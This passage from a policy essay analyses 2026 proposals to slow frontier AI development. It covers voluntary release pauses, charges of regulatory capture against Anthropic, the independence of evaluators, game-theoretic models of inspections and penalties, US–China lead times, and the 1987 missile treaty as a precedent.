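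Grande (2026) reported that the leaders of both companies pointed to such voluntary pauses when they asked for stricter rules. But a release pause may have more than one cause. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. A company in that position has little choice but to delay a release. It can still use the unreleased model for its own research, so a pause in releases doesn't necessarily slow the race.

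Other work continued. Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in September. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the slowdown, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases are weak evidence of whether Google slowed its research after September, since it must have started work on the models earlier. But Google released finished models while a competitor was holding its own back, as a free rider would.

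Anthropic also went ahead with selling shares to the public, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical opinion piece that puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. A six-week delay is easier to explain to new shareholders than a two-year one, and a slowdown imposed by law equally on every company would be easier to explain than either.

### The charge of regulatory capture

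David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies want such a law for the wrong reason. In September he told them to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large developer can absorb but a small one can't.

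Townhall gives the example of American airlines, which gained so much influence over their regulator that it never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Il Foglio adds that Anthropic's promise to accept evaluators puts it at a disadvantage only until the government imposes the same burden on its rivals. The newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists," which refers to the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. It says Anthropic plays both roles.

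Critics also question whether the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei named in his first essay, takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and an evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report its client.

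Defenders have answers to some of these objections. The waiting period would apply to a developer whose new model advances the frontier, so it would slow the leader more than companies still catching up. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, although a startup would face the costs once it reached the frontier. Many industries thrive under safety regulation, as Kahn (2026) argued in August in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

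Townhall complained that Amodei's first essay said nothing about legal liability for harm, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more damage. *Part 2* says companies should remain liable even if they obey the new rules, and states should be free to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But Amodei's support for chip controls and for measures against copying American models matches Anthropic's commercial interests, whatever the motives behind it.

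The danger from AI and the risk of regulatory capture can both be real. A suspicious legislator could keep the waiting period, have the government choose and pay the evaluators, and refuse any exemption from liability. If the companies then withdrew their support, Sacks would have better evidence for his charge of capture. These changes wouldn't solve a problem raised by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup. He says Amodei's plan does much to align AI but nothing to align the officials who could shut it down.

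### What would bind them

How many developers have to join depends on how long the slowdown should last. If those that join stop completely and the rest continue at the same speed, the pause can last only until the closest developer outside the agreement catches up.

| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Approximate time until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another leading American developer | A few months at most |
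| The four companies in the lawsuit | Meta | 4 months |
| All American frontier developers | A Chinese developer | 6 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese frontier developers | A developer elsewhere | Unknown |

The first and third rows come from Amodei, and the second is based on Townhall's estimate for Meta's openly available models. Developers that slow down without stopping also can't gain more time than their lead if they want to stay ahead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

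China may slow down too if its developers depend on American progress, as ChinaTalk argued. Suppose that American developers are 12 months of full-speed work from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are 9 months behind them. Chinese developers would then need 21 months to reach that level, so the Americans could take 9 extra months without arriving after them. If China's progress slowed by a quarter, its developers would need 28 months, and the Americans could take 16 extra. Amodei wants a year or two, and on these numbers an American slowdown could provide one year but not two.

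Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China turned out to be determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan is risky because the pause would use up the American lead, and if the talks lasted a year, the United States might have to resume from behind.

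Any agreement also needs inspections, and how good they have to be depends on the game. In the earlier stag hunt, a side should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Suppose it is only 60 percent sure, and an inspector who is right 80 percent of the time reports that the rival is being careful. The side's confidence rises to about 86 percent, which is enough. But if the inspector approves 95 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of reckless ones, the same report raises the side's confidence to only 64 percent. An independent inspector who makes mistakes is therefore more useful than a well-informed one who nearly always approves.

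In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections deter cheating only if there is also a penalty. With the payoffs in the first table, a penalty of just over 1 point is enough if inspectors always catch cheats. If they catch half, the penalty must be more than 2 points, and if they catch one in ten, more than 10. The White House accord has outside auditors but no legal penalty, so it could reassure companies in a stag hunt but would do little to deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma.

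Congress could supply the penalty for American companies by letting an agency block their training runs or releases. A law would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't need to agree with one another. It would cover unwilling companies too, which is why Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to pace AI.

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, either could punish cheating by racing again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The United States could also threaten to cut off China's supply of chips. But it already restricts China's access to the most advanced ones, so it would first have to offer China more chips in return for compliance.

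Anthropic pointed to past agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for its pause. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and each let the other's inspectors in to check. Two countries were enough because they held most of the world's missiles of this kind. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked.

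An agreement on AI would have outsiders from the start, and they could become important much faster than China did as a missile power. The agreement could apply to anyone whose models reach a certain capability, rather than to a list of today's leaders, and its members could refuse to sell chips to developers that reach it and won't join. Small developers could then work freely until they came near the frontier. The agreement would not control models that companies have already released for anyone to download, because its members could not recall the copies.
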